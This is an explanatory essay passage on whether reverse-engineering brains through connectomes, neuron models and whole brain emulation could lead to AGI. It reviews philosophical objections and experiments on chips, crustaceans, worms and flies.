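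Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, also objects to the thought experiment about replacing neurons with chips. A chip might respond a millisecond early or late, and with billions of chips such differences would affect behaviour, so the person would not go on exactly as before. Chalmers replied that neurons are noisy, so a chip need only stay within the range of responses the original might have given. Godfrey-Smith answered that neurons change whenever they are active, so small differences build up.

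That answer matters to anyone who hopes to preserve a particular person's mind, but it matters much less for AGI, because any two people are both intelligent even though their brains differ by far more than a few milliseconds in timing.

### What a replacement neuron would have to do

Rosa Cao challenges the idea of rebuilding cognition more directly. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), she sets consciousness aside and asks whether anything unlike a brain could be organised like one. She thinks this is much less likely than philosophers have supposed, because evolution gave the same parts of the brain many jobs at once.

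A chip that replaced one neuron would have to do much more than receive and send spikes:

- It would have to detect chemicals such as nitric oxide, which passes straight through cell membranes, at an enormous number of places.
- It would have to change its own connections and future responses as the neuron would have done.
- It might have to reproduce some of the cell's metabolism. Seth cites research by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels suggesting that some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of metabolism.

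Each requirement rules out some materials, and together they may rule out everything that isn't very similar to a neuron. Seth concludes that only another neuron could replace a neuron perfectly.

This objection is strong against the thought experiment but weaker against whole brain emulation. A chip in a living brain has to deal with real nitric oxide, whereas an emulated neuron would be surrounded by other emulated parts, and a programmer could represent the gas as a number that varies from place to place. Cao replies that emulation could require an impractical amount of computing, since simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes a huge amount. The strength of this reply depends on whether an emulation has to model individual proteins, and estimates of the computing required vary enormously with the level of detail.

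Cao also rejects the argument that because "an answer is an answer", problem-solving can't depend on the material that carries it out. A chess program can display its move or speak it aloud, but this doesn't show that the process that chose the move could run in any material. She is right, but AGI doesn't need to reach good answers the way a brain does. Cao is agnostic, or even optimistic, about reproducing narrow abilities in other materials. Her doubts are about the whole collection of mental states that an animal has in ordinary life.

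### How strong the objections are

Campero and colleagues classify objections to consciousness in digital AI by their force. Some imply that digital consciousness is impossible, and others that practical obstacles make it unlikely. A separate class covers views on which consciousness depends on something besides computation that a digital machine might still have.

They treat Seth, Godfrey-Smith and Cao as raising practical obstacles. The philosopher Evan Thompson ties consciousness to the way living things produce themselves, so they put him among those who think consciousness depends on something besides computation. They don't classify the Chinese room, because Searle's target could be only programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, or all computation. Johnjoe McFadden does imply that conventional computers can't be conscious, because he thinks consciousness resides in the brain's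 electromagnetic field.

The objections are weaker still for cognition. Searle's argument is compatible with a program having any ability, and Seth and Godfrey-Smith mostly accept that machines can be intelligent without being alive. Cao gives good reasons to expect that the brain's organisation will be hard to reproduce, but doesn't prove that it's impossible. A machine organised differently might also have the same abilities.

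### The power of a single neuron

One piece of biological evidence for this view is how much a single cell can do. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure this by training artificial networks to imitate a neuron from a rat's cortex. They found that a network needed five to eight layers to do so, the figure Quanta Magazine mentions.

The networks imitated a detailed computer model of the neuron. The researchers sent random spikes to more than a thousand simulated synapses and trained the networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the model would fire. Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, channels that open fully only if the synapse receives a signal while the membrane is already excited. Without them, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

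The model left out learning, neuromodulators and gene activity, so a living neuron may well be more complicated. But the model ran on an ordinary computer, so the result can't show that neurons do something computers can't. The number of layers needed also depends on the kind of network. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same model with a single, more elaborate artificial neuron that had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with millions in the layered network.

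Another result concerns XOR, or "exclusive or", a rule that gives a yes when exactly one of two inputs is on.

| Input A | Input B | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A simple artificial neuron can't compute this. It multiplies each input by a weight and fires if the total exceeds a threshold θ:

*w*ₐ*A* + *w*ᵦ*B* > θ

The neuron must not fire when both inputs are off, so its threshold θ can't be negative. It must fire when either input is on alone, so each weight must exceed θ. But then the sum of the weights also exceeds θ, so the neuron wrongly fires when both inputs are on. Engineers normally solve this by adding another layer.

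In *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, the software company Galois cites evidence that a single neuron can compute XOR. Albert Gidon and colleagues reported this evidence in 2020 after recording from brain tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. Some dendrites produced an electrical pulse that was largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger it and shrank as the input grew stronger. One input could therefore trigger the pulse, while two together suppressed it. The team used a computer model to show that such a cell could compute XOR, but did not train a living neuron to do so.

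The discovery changed what neuroscientists thought one human neuron could do. A programmer can get the same behavior from an artificial neuron by setting both weights to 1 and having it fire only when the total of its weighted inputs is between 0.5 and 1.5.

### Glia, neuromodulators and changes inside cells

Neurons share the brain with glia, cells that biologists long regarded as mere support. Galois complains that artificial networks leave glia out. Astrocytes, which are star-shaped glia, wrap around synapses, and one human astrocyte may touch more than a million of them.

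Recent experiments suggest that astrocytes take part in the brain's signalling. Researchers had generally assumed that noradrenaline, a neuromodulator that makes an animal more alert, changes synapses by acting on neurons. In 2025 Katheryn Lefton, Thomas Papouin and colleagues found that in mice, astrocytes detected the noradrenaline and signalled to neurons with a second chemical. The effect on synapses did not depend on the neurons' own noradrenaline receptors. In 2026 Olena Bukalo, Andrew Holmes and colleagues reported that disrupting astrocytes in a mouse's amygdala, a region involved in fear, also disrupted how nearby neurons represented fear memories.

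These findings are a problem for brain models that contain only neurons, but they don't show that glia do anything a program can't represent. In 2025 Leo Kozachkov, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Dmitry Krotov published a theory in which astrocytes greatly increase the number of memories a network can store. A computer can run the theory's equations, though nobody has confirmed that brains work this way.

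Researchers disagree about how easily engineers could imitate neuromodulators in artificial networks. The neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine that nobody would know where to put them. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who leads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, thinks programmers can replace the molecules with algorithms that have similar effects. In preliminary work, his team found that artificial networks learned better when their neurons fired at different rates. The result is modest, but it shows how engineers can test whether a biological detail is useful.

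Learning also involves changes inside the cell. In 2025 Johannes Gräff's laboratory altered the chemical marks that control the gene *Arc* in the neurons that held a particular memory in mice. Reducing the gene's activity weakened the animals' recall, and increasing it strengthened their recall. *Arc* helps to adjust synapses, so the nucleus may control how synapses store a memory without storing the memory itself.

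In another 2025 study, William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama watched synapses in mice that were learning a movement. Synapses on some branches of a neuron grew stronger when they were active at the same time as their neighbours, while those on other branches of the same cell grew stronger when they were active as the whole neuron fired. A program could apply a different rule to each branch, but researchers first had to discover that the branches follow different rules.

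### How much of this is trivial in software?

Patel asked Marblestone whether this cellular machinery does much that a few lines of code couldn't. Marblestone wasn't sure, but he suspected that a lot of it exists because a cell has no easy way to change its own settings. His example was a neuron adjusting all its synapses together.

Suppose a neuron fires twice as often as it should. It can calm down by weakening all its inputs in proportion, which preserves the differences between them. To do this, it may have to signal to its nucleus and then send new instructions or materials out to thousands of synapses. A program just multiplies each weight by the same number:

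new weight = old weight × (target firing rate ÷ actual firing rate)

If the neuron fired 10 times a second instead of 5, weights of 2, 4 and 6 would become 1, 2 and 3. Some glial activity may belong in the same category, since Cao notes that glia help neurons make this kind of adjustment by releasing a growth factor.

Marblestone accepts that some cells do more. An animal learns to blink at the right moment if a flash of light regularly comes just before a puff of air to its eye. Certain cells in the cerebellum seem to store the length of the delay between the two in the cell body, rather than in a chain of synapses as one might have expected. Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues found evidence for this in ferrets in 2014. They directly stimulated the fibres leading to these cells, and the cells still learned when to respond.

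Even this exception is easy to program, because a program can represent a delay as a number. But an operation is easy to program only after somebody has worked out what it is, and neuroscientists don't yet know which cellular processes merely adjust weights and which do something nobody has thought of. The complexity of cells is therefore a better reason to doubt that people will soon find the brain's method than to doubt that a computer could run it.

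Seth describes measurements that could help settle how much detail matters by testing whether knowing what happens at a finer level improves predictions about a coarser one. If a model with synapses and a few slow variables predicted how living tissue behaves and learns as well as a model with detailed chemistry, that would favour substrate independence. If each additional layer of chemistry kept improving the predictions, that would favour Cao's view, especially if leaving it out made the model worse at learning. It would be stronger evidence still if even very detailed simulations persistently lacked an ability that animals have.

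Godfrey-Smith mentions people who think that intelligence beyond a very low level requires something like a living brain. AI systems that prove famous conjectures already make this hard to believe. An AGI running on ordinary chips would refute the claim that general intelligence needs living matter, though it wouldn't show whether the machine felt anything.

### Computing with living neurons

If cognition requires living matter, engineers could still build with it. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues, most of them at the Australian company Cortical Labs, connected about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrical pulses signaled the ball's position, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received predictable stimulation after a hit and random stimulation after a miss. Rallies grew longer within five minutes, though the cells still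 played poorly.

In 2025 Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, a computer containing living human neurons. Early in 2026 a developer used one with about 200,000 neurons to play the shooting game Doom. The system did better than random play but much worse than a good human player. An ordinary program has to translate the game into electrical pulses and the cells' activity into moves. If that program also learns, a rising score doesn't by itself show how much the neurons have learned.

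Other researchers use organoids, small clumps of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. In 2026 Ash Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, reported that they had trained mouse organoids to balance a virtual pole on a moving cart. A program chose which neurons to stimulate based on what had helped before. With this method, the organoids met the team's standard in 46% of training cycles, compared with 4.5% when the program chose neurons at random. They lost the improvement after a 45-minute rest.

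A simple program can balance the pole almost perfectly, so these systems are far from AGI. They may still be useful for studying how neurons learn. Mattia Gazzola, whose team at the University of Illinois joins living neurons to artificial components, told Quanta Magazine that he sees this combination as a way to reach abilities such as creativity and curiosity. Seth worries more about consciousness appearing by accident in organoids than in language models, and Godfrey-Smith expects organoids to raise practical problems quite soon.

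Living hardware would also lack some of the main advantages of software. Marblestone points out that nobody can copy a brain or read and edit all its synapses. A company that successfully trained one living computer would have to train the next one separately, because it couldn't copy what the first had learned.

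## Whether wiring diagrams and recordings reveal how a nervous system works

Software avoids the drawbacks of living hardware, but someone has to work out what to program. Most people who hope to reverse-engineer a brain expect to learn this from wiring diagrams and recordings of activity. Their main factual dispute with their critics is whether such data would be enough. Researchers have tested this on a microchip and on several animals with small nervous systems.

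### A microchip that plays Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscientists' methods on a machine that engineers already understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon, and traced the wiring with software and by hand, much as researchers trace neurons. The result was a complete connectome of 3,510 transistors, the chip's tiny switches. A simulation based on it can run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

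Doctors have long inferred what a brain region does from what patients lose when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording applied the same reasoning to the chip. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on, and counted a game as broken if the chip failed to draw the game's first picture.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game lost | 1,565 |
| One game lost | 186 |
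| Two games lost | 200 |
| All three games lost | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

No part of the chip is specific to Donkey Kong. The game is a list of instructions held in memory, and the chip carries out simple operations such as adding two numbers or copying a number from one place to another. If a broken transistor spoils an operation that only Donkey Kong needs while starting up, only Donkey Kong fails. The same transistor might also stop a fourth game that nobody tried. A neuroscientist might mistakenly conclude from such failures that each of the 186 transistors in the second row is specialised for one game, some of them for Donkey Kong.

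Other standard methods were not much more informative. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose switching rate varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel, although none of the five they displayed had a direct role in setting it. When they averaged activity over patches of the chip, they saw rhythms that resembled brain waves but were only by-products of the computation. They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. These signals are real, but knowing about them does little to explain how the chip computes.

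Jonas and Kording say they could not have done the study without the wiring diagram, because it made the simulation possible. But the diagram was enough to simulate the chip only because every transistor behaves in the same known way, which is not true of neurons. The chip is therefore an encouraging example for people who want to copy a brain, provided they can find out how its parts behave, but a discouraging one for people who expect an explanation to emerge from the data.

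Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, called the comparison between chips and brains "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. He said a chip's software is separate from its hardware, whereas a brain's circuits change whenever it learns. Brains also have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and evolution has specialised them for jobs such as spotting an angry face.

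Sejnowski's point about software is a good objection to the lesion test. No part of a general-purpose chip could be specialised for a game, but parts of the brain are specialised for particular functions. Henry Molaison's surgery, for example, took away one kind of memory and left another intact, so neuroscientists were right to conclude that the two depend on different tissue.

His objection is weaker against the other tests. Jonas and Kording point out that most of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It also behaves the same way every time, and experimenters can change anything in it. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more if they had made the chip repeat a single operation, or had known in advance to look for a circuit that adds. This is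 a reason to seek better theories and cleaner experiments, but it doesn't show that the data could never be enough.

They also suggest trying new methods on chips before trusting them on brains. This would be a useful test for the AI systems that some people expect to decode the brain. The chip would have to be unfamiliar, though, because an AI system's training data may include explanations of how the 6502 works.

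### Many circuits with the same rhythm

Byrnes's example of a mechanism that is hard to explain, a circuit of about thirty neurons, is the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters. Part of it produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. In lobsters, each cycle takes about one and a half seconds.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) investigated how precisely a lobster has to set its neurons and synapses to produce this rhythm. They simplified the circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. They made five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third, let each synapse have one of five or six strengths, and simulated every combination:

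- Neurons: 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 combinations
- Synapses: 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations
- Circuits: 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000

About four million of these circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of the bursts, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 features were within the normal range. These circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum, while the seventh nearly always had to be weak.

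This is a problem of identifiability. Someone who had recorded the rhythm perfectly, and who knew which neurons connect to which, would still have hundreds of thousands of circuits to choose from. In general, a model with settings θ makes a prediction *f*(θ), which researchers compare with their data *y*. The data identify the mechanism only if one value of θ, or a group of very similar values, gives

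*f*(θ) ≈ *y*

Better measurements of the same thing may not help. Suppose two synapses together deliver 10 units of current to a neuron, and a researcher can measure only the total. The synapses might supply 7 and 3 units, or 2 and 8, and measuring the total more precisely will not show which. But if the researcher blocks the first synapse, 3 units will remain in one case and 8 in the other. Experiments that interfere with a circuit can therefore settle questions that passive recordings leave open.

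Real circuits can also have hidden differences that start to matter when conditions change. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* describes how crustacean circuits that normally produce the same rhythm break down in different ways at extreme temperatures.

Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models could show how real circuits are built, because living lobsters might use only a small part of the range the models covered. Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that many of their model circuits might stop working properly under the neuromodulators a real animal releases. However, *Brain's Best Kept Secret* reports that recordings from animals confirmed the main point, since animals with the same rhythm have circuits that differ in structure.

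This partly helps people who want to copy a brain. A copy that only has to work does not need to match every setting of the original, and about one in 45 of the simulated circuits would do. But the settings have to suit one another, so averaging several working circuits may produce one that fails. Suppose a circuit works only when the product of two strengths is 36. Strengths of 2 and 18 work, and so do 18 and 2, but their averages, 10 and 10, give a product of 100. In 2002 Jorge Golowasch and colleagues reported this kind of failure in a model neuron built from averaged measurements. An emulation that combined data from many brains, as Schons expects the first ones to do, could have the same problem.

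Wiring diagrams may also leave out the settings that matter most. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* found that the rhythmic circuits it modeled tolerate errors in the strength of their synapses better than errors in the neurons' own ion channels. Electron microscope images give some idea of a synapse's strength but show little about the channels.

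Researchers can at least find out how much their data leave uncertain by estimating the full range of model settings that fit. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* presents a method that does this with a neural network, and applies it to a model of the crab's circuit with 31 adjustable settings. The method cannot distinguish between settings that fit equally well, but it can help researchers plan an experiment that would.

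### The worm's wiring and its signals

Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, though *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that it left a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Researchers have had this diagram for forty years. If wiring were enough to explain how a nervous system works, they should be able to use the diagram to predict how a signal spreads from one neuron to the rest.

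Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested such predictions directly. They bred worms with neurons that fire in response to purple light and glow more brightly when active. In 113 worms, they used a laser to activate one neuron at a time, every 30 seconds, while recording the others. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the worm's head. In 1,310 pairs, or about 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

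The researchers then simulated the same experiment in a model based on the connectome. They used gene activity to estimate which connections excite and which inhibit, and the model allowed signals to travel by indirect routes. When it predicted a strong response, the measured response did tend to be stronger. But across all the pairs its predictions were poor, with an *R*² below zero:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² ÷ Σ(measured − average)²

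A perfect model scores 1. A score below zero means that it would have been more accurate to guess the average response every time.

Wrong guesses about the strength of each synapse could have caused this. Randi and colleagues therefore used a computer to find the strength and sign of every known connection that best matched the measurements. The fit improved but was still poor, which suggested that some signals travel by routes missing from the diagram.

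Besides signaling through synapses, neurons release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. In worms with a mutation that disrupts this release, neural signaling matched the wiring diagram somewhat better, and researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only in this way. A neuron called RID, for example, has few outgoing synapses, all of them weak, but many neurons responded when the researchers activated it.

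Researchers can also map these "wireless" connections. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines records of which neurons make which chemicals and receptors with laboratory tests of which receptors respond to which chemicals. The resulting draft map covers the whole nervous system but doesn't show how strong each connection is at a given moment. Still, it suggests that the wiring diagram falls short more because data are missing than because of a limit on what anyone could know.

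The poor fit may also have less interesting causes. The worms were immobilised during recording, and they were unhealthy even when free, moving at about 0.02 millimetres a second compared with 0.15 for normal worms. The model's assumptions about how quickly neurons respond could be wrong. Drifting chemicals may also matter less in larger brains, where they have further to travel. But even without a model, Randi and colleagues found that a large fraction of directly connected pairs of neurons showed no functional connection.

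Measurements of how the worm's neurons respond to stimulation predicted their spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did. This supports the case for recording from brains, as long as researchers also intervene in them.

In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, a simulated worm that joins detailed model neurons to a soft body with muscles. The body wriggles towards food, and its movements change what the neurons sense. *From small brains to smart machines* says that a model of this kind, which combines brain, body and surroundings, could replace some slow experiments on living worms. That depends on whether the model responds as a living worm would when researchers interfere with it, which realistic wriggling doesn't show.

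*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* uses a more informative test, stimulating simulated neurons one at a time and comparing the responses with the 2023 atlas. Left alone, the network settled into a state that favoured forward movement, a bias that another group had also found. However, the model covers only a core set of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. Apparently nobody has yet built a model of the whole worm from its wiring that predicts the atlas well.

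### What the fly's wiring predicted

Wiring has been more useful in the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the connectome of the adult brain into a working model. They simulated every neuron with leaky integrate-and-fire equations and used software estimates, based on microscope images, of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. The model leaves out hormones, learning and most differences between types of neuron.

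When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that respond to taste in real flies and that flies need to start feeding. The model also predicted which other neurons would activate the motor neurons for feeding, and the team confirmed predictions by activating neurons with light in living flies. When the team activated the model's touch-sensing neurons from the antennae, activity reached a small circuit that makes flies groom.

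These results are impressive for such a simple model, but they cover only a few behaviours. Futurism reported that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, which makes the achievement sound broader than it was. The model had no body, so it could predict only which neurons would fire.

The same year, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Their network has tens of thousands of neurons of 64 types. The connectome showed which cells connect, but not how strongly each synapse acts or how quickly each neuron responds. The team set these values by training the network to detect motion in videos, without using recordings from flies. Its neurons then responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies.

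Knowing what the circuit is for made up for many missing measurements. In Marr's terms, an idea about the top level helped the researchers fill in the bottom one. This worked well for motion detection, a precise task that a programmer can turn into a training goal. It will be harder in regions whose function nobody can state so clearly.

### Comparisons with shuffled wiring

A connectome model's success might depend little on its exact wiring and more on general features, such as how many connections each neuron has. To check, researchers rearrange the connections at random while preserving such features, then see whether the model performs worse.

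Liu (2026) argues in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that many of these comparisons are unfair. Modellers often adjust everything the connectome leaves out until the real wiring works, then use the same settings with the shuffled wiring. The shuffled version may do worse only because nobody adjusted the settings for it.

To demonstrate this, Liu gave the fly vision model a mirror image of its wiring. The mirrored network can do the task almost as well as the original if it has suitable settings, but with the original's settings it did worse than a spatially shuffled network in all 50 versions of the model. Retraining for ten times longer did not change this ranking. When retraining lasted fifty times longer, the ranking depended on which saved version of the network Liu used.

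Liu also examined a model of the mushroom body, the part of an insect's brain that learns to associate smells with rewards and punishments. Adjusting the model to suit the real wiring gave one class of neurons an unusually small share of the activity. When Liu raised that share to about 44%, as imaging suggests, the model with real wiring failed to learn. Living flies learn with this wiring, so Liu concludes that something is wrong with the model.

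The comparison is clearer in the fly's compass, where a patch of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the fly turns, and the patch's position represents the direction the fly is facing. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports a pilot study that trained 18 networks to remember a heading. Six had the real wiring, six had a 25% shuffle, and six had the heaviest shuffle, which moved 70% of the connections.

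Two of the networks with real wiring did about as well as guessing, with an error of 88 degrees. Over 40 steps, the most heavily shuffled networks remembered the heading as well as the other four networks with real wiring, and better than the less shuffled ones. But activity formed a ring in all four of those with real wiring and in none of the 12 shuffled networks, which had learned to do the task another way.

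An engineer who needs a device that remembers headings could use any of the successful networks, but the score alone could easily mislead a biologist who wants to know how flies remember headings. The pilot was too small to show how often this happens.

The trained networks were also fragile. Changing every connection by 1%, in the most harmful combination, raised the typical error from 3 degrees to 21. The study's main finding is that two reconstructions of this circuit can differ about as much as two flies do, and that these differences make trained models fail. Real flies keep their bearings despite such variation, so they presumably correct for it in some way that the models lack, perhaps through plasticity.

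*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) compares a simplified mathematical model of a fly larva's brain with several kinds of scrambled network, and the results suggest which features depend on exact wiring. The overall size of the response depended mainly on the number and strength of the neurons' connections. Exact wiring mattered for where an input went and for patterns of activity in the mushroom body. The study's claims don't extend to activity in living larvae, but its result fits with Shiu's success in following signals from taste neurons to the neurons that control feeding.

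### Eon's fly and the digital sphinx

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. The company said it had "uploaded" a fly. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* attributed the behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The company combined Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's vision model with NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. The program repeats four steps:

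1. Something happens to the virtual fly, such as touching sugar, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, including two for steering and one for walking forwards.
4. Separate controllers turn these commands into movements, which change what the fly senses.

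In a real fly, more than a thousand neurons carry commands out of the brain, and a nerve cord, roughly equivalent to a spinal cord, turns those commands into leg movements. Eon's model leaves out the nerve cord and uses controllers that learned to walk by imitating real flies. Eon's engineers chose some of the links between neurons and movements by hand, and they describe the model's visual activity as somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on behaviour.

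The brain model therefore selects among a few actions but never coordinates the legs. A short program could make similar selections by triggering grooming when the body is dusty, eating when it touches sugar, and walking towards food otherwise. The video can't show whether the connectome does anything that such a program couldn't.

Eon acknowledges that its fly doesn't prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's behaviour. Shiu, now the company's head of engineering, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Either name fits much better than "upload". Joining existing models into a working loop is still useful because it lets researchers test different ways of connecting a brain to a body.

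Lifelike movement does not require a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically under the control of an ordinary artificial neural network, which researchers trained to copy the movements of real flies.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) answered Eon by connecting a fly's body to the nervous system of a worm, *C. elegans*. They built a network from the worm's connectome and kept its connections fixed. Signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through randomly chosen connections. A separate artificial network, the decoder, converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs.

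The researchers trained the decoder by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the leg movements of real flies. The worm-controlled fly soon walked realistically, although worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. All the learning took place in the decoder. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can reproduce behaviour accurately while being biologically meaningless.

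The strength of evidence for a claim depends on how likely that evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose someone gives a fly model a 10% chance of working like a real fly. A good model has a 95% chance of walking realistically, but a meaningless one with a trained decoder has a 90% chance. Seeing the model walk therefore raises the chance that it is good from 10% to only about 10.5%. If good models passed a different test 95% of the time and meaningless ones only 5% of the time, passing it would raise the chance to about 68%. These figures are invented, but they show why a test that meaningless models usually fail would be more informative than a better video of the model walking.

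The reviews eLife published with *The digital sphinx* supported its warning but found weaknesses in the experiment. Brunton and colleagues wrote that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome, but did not test one. The reviewers asked for this comparison and for one with a shuffled connectome. Without these comparisons, the experiment does not show whether the worm's wiring contributed anything.

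The decoder could have used a real rhythm-producing circuit, since a worm moves by rhythmic bending and a fly's walk is also rhythmic. One reviewer suspected that the same result would be harder to get with visual navigation, or with a task that needs a compass like the fly's, and that seems likely. The sphinx is good evidence that walking is a lenient test, but it doesn't show that every behaviour is.

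Brunton and colleagues knew from the start that their model was meaningless, because they had given a fly the nervous system of a worm. The same reviewer asked whether, with a fly's connectome and correctly connected senses, they could have discovered from the results alone that the model was bad. Another reviewer suggested that a meaningful model might use only a few of its neurons for a given task, but nobody has shown that this is a reliable sign. Silencing particular neurons in the model seems a more promising test, since researchers can do the same in a living fly.

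### Which experiments would settle it

A fly's wiring, combined with very simple model neurons, predicted which cells take part in feeding and grooming, which supports people who expect reverse engineering to succeed. Sceptics can point out that the worm's wiring diagram is four decades old and still gives poor predictions of how signals spread through the animal. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Shiu's team mostly predicted which neurons would respond in particular circuits, while Randi and colleagues also tested how strongly neurons responded, across most of the pairs in the worm's head. Wiring appears to reveal a good deal about where signals can go, but much less about how strong they will be.

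The worm is the best animal for testing whole brain emulation, because biologists can identify each of its neurons and have already mapped both its synapses and the chemical signals that travel between neurons outside them. Researchers would still need to measure how each type of neuron behaves, then build and tune a model. They would use it to predict what happens in new worms when they activate two neurons at once, silence others, change the temperature, or train the animals. For comparison, they would have to tune models with shuffled wiring just as much. If the model with the real wiring predicted clearly better than these, and about as accurately as the worms' natural variation allows, the central idea behind emulation would have worked for a whole animal.

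If the worm model still failed after researchers had measured every type of neuron, that would be strong evidence that emulation needs far more biological detail than its supporters hope. Success would be less decisive for larger brains, because most worm neurons don't fire spikes and complete measurements of 302 cells are a poor guide to the cost of scanning and measuring billions. The next test would be whether a fly model could learn to avoid a smell after punishment, with changes at the same synapses as in a living fly.

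None of this would settle the question for Byrnes, who expects a worm's nervous system to be harder to explain than the main principles of human intelligence. Testing his view would require an animal with a cortex, such as a mouse. Researchers would have to propose a learning rule, predict how blocking part of it would change what the mouse learns, and confirm the prediction. They would also have to show that a program using the rule learns comparable tasks from about as little experience as the mouse needs. Researchers could also use mice to test models trained on recordings alone, by silencing groups of neurons that had always been active in the training data and comparing the animal's response with the model's prediction.

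## Whether this route would arrive before other kinds of AI

Experiments on learning in mice could take many years, and AI companies are not waiting for the results. Schons counts only a few hundred researchers worldwide working on brain emulation. People will reach AGI by reverse-engineering the brain only if this work succeeds before other kinds of AI do, or supplies something the companies can't build AGI without.

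### What AI has taken from neuroscience

The convolutional network is the clearest case of AI borrowing from the brain. Around 1960 Hubel and Wiesel found that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge at one angle in one place, while others respond to the same edge anywhere in a small area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima designed a network that alternated layers modeled on these two kinds of cell. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a similar network to read handwritten postcodes. Even this design departs from biology, because it uses the same weights at every position in the image. Neurons in different places have separate synapses, and no known mechanism keeps the strengths of those synapses identical.

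With temporal-difference learning, the engineers came first. Richard Sutton published the method in 1988, drawing on psychologists' theories of how animals learn but not on recordings of neurons. The program keeps an estimate, *V*, of the reward it can expect from each situation. After every step it corrects the estimate using a prediction error:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward just received, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a light always comes on before a drop of juice worth 1, and set γ to 1 for simplicity. At first the program predicts no reward, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Eventually it learns that the light is worth 1. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the light, which comes without warning, produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If no juice follows the light,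 the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Wolfram Schultz had recorded the same pattern in monkeys. Their dopamine neurons fired at the juice before training and at the signal afterwards, and fell silent at the moment expected juice did not arrive. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained these recordings using Sutton's prediction error.

Marblestone largely agreed with Patel's suggestion that ideas often go from AI to neuroscience in this way. He said that convolutional networks trained on ordinary pictures predict activity in the visual cortex better than neuroscientists' other models. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki thinks this approach is a mistake, because the concepts of psychology and AI are human inventions and researchers should start from whatever units the brain uses. Marblestone would fund both kinds of work, but he expects the one that borrows from AI to get further.

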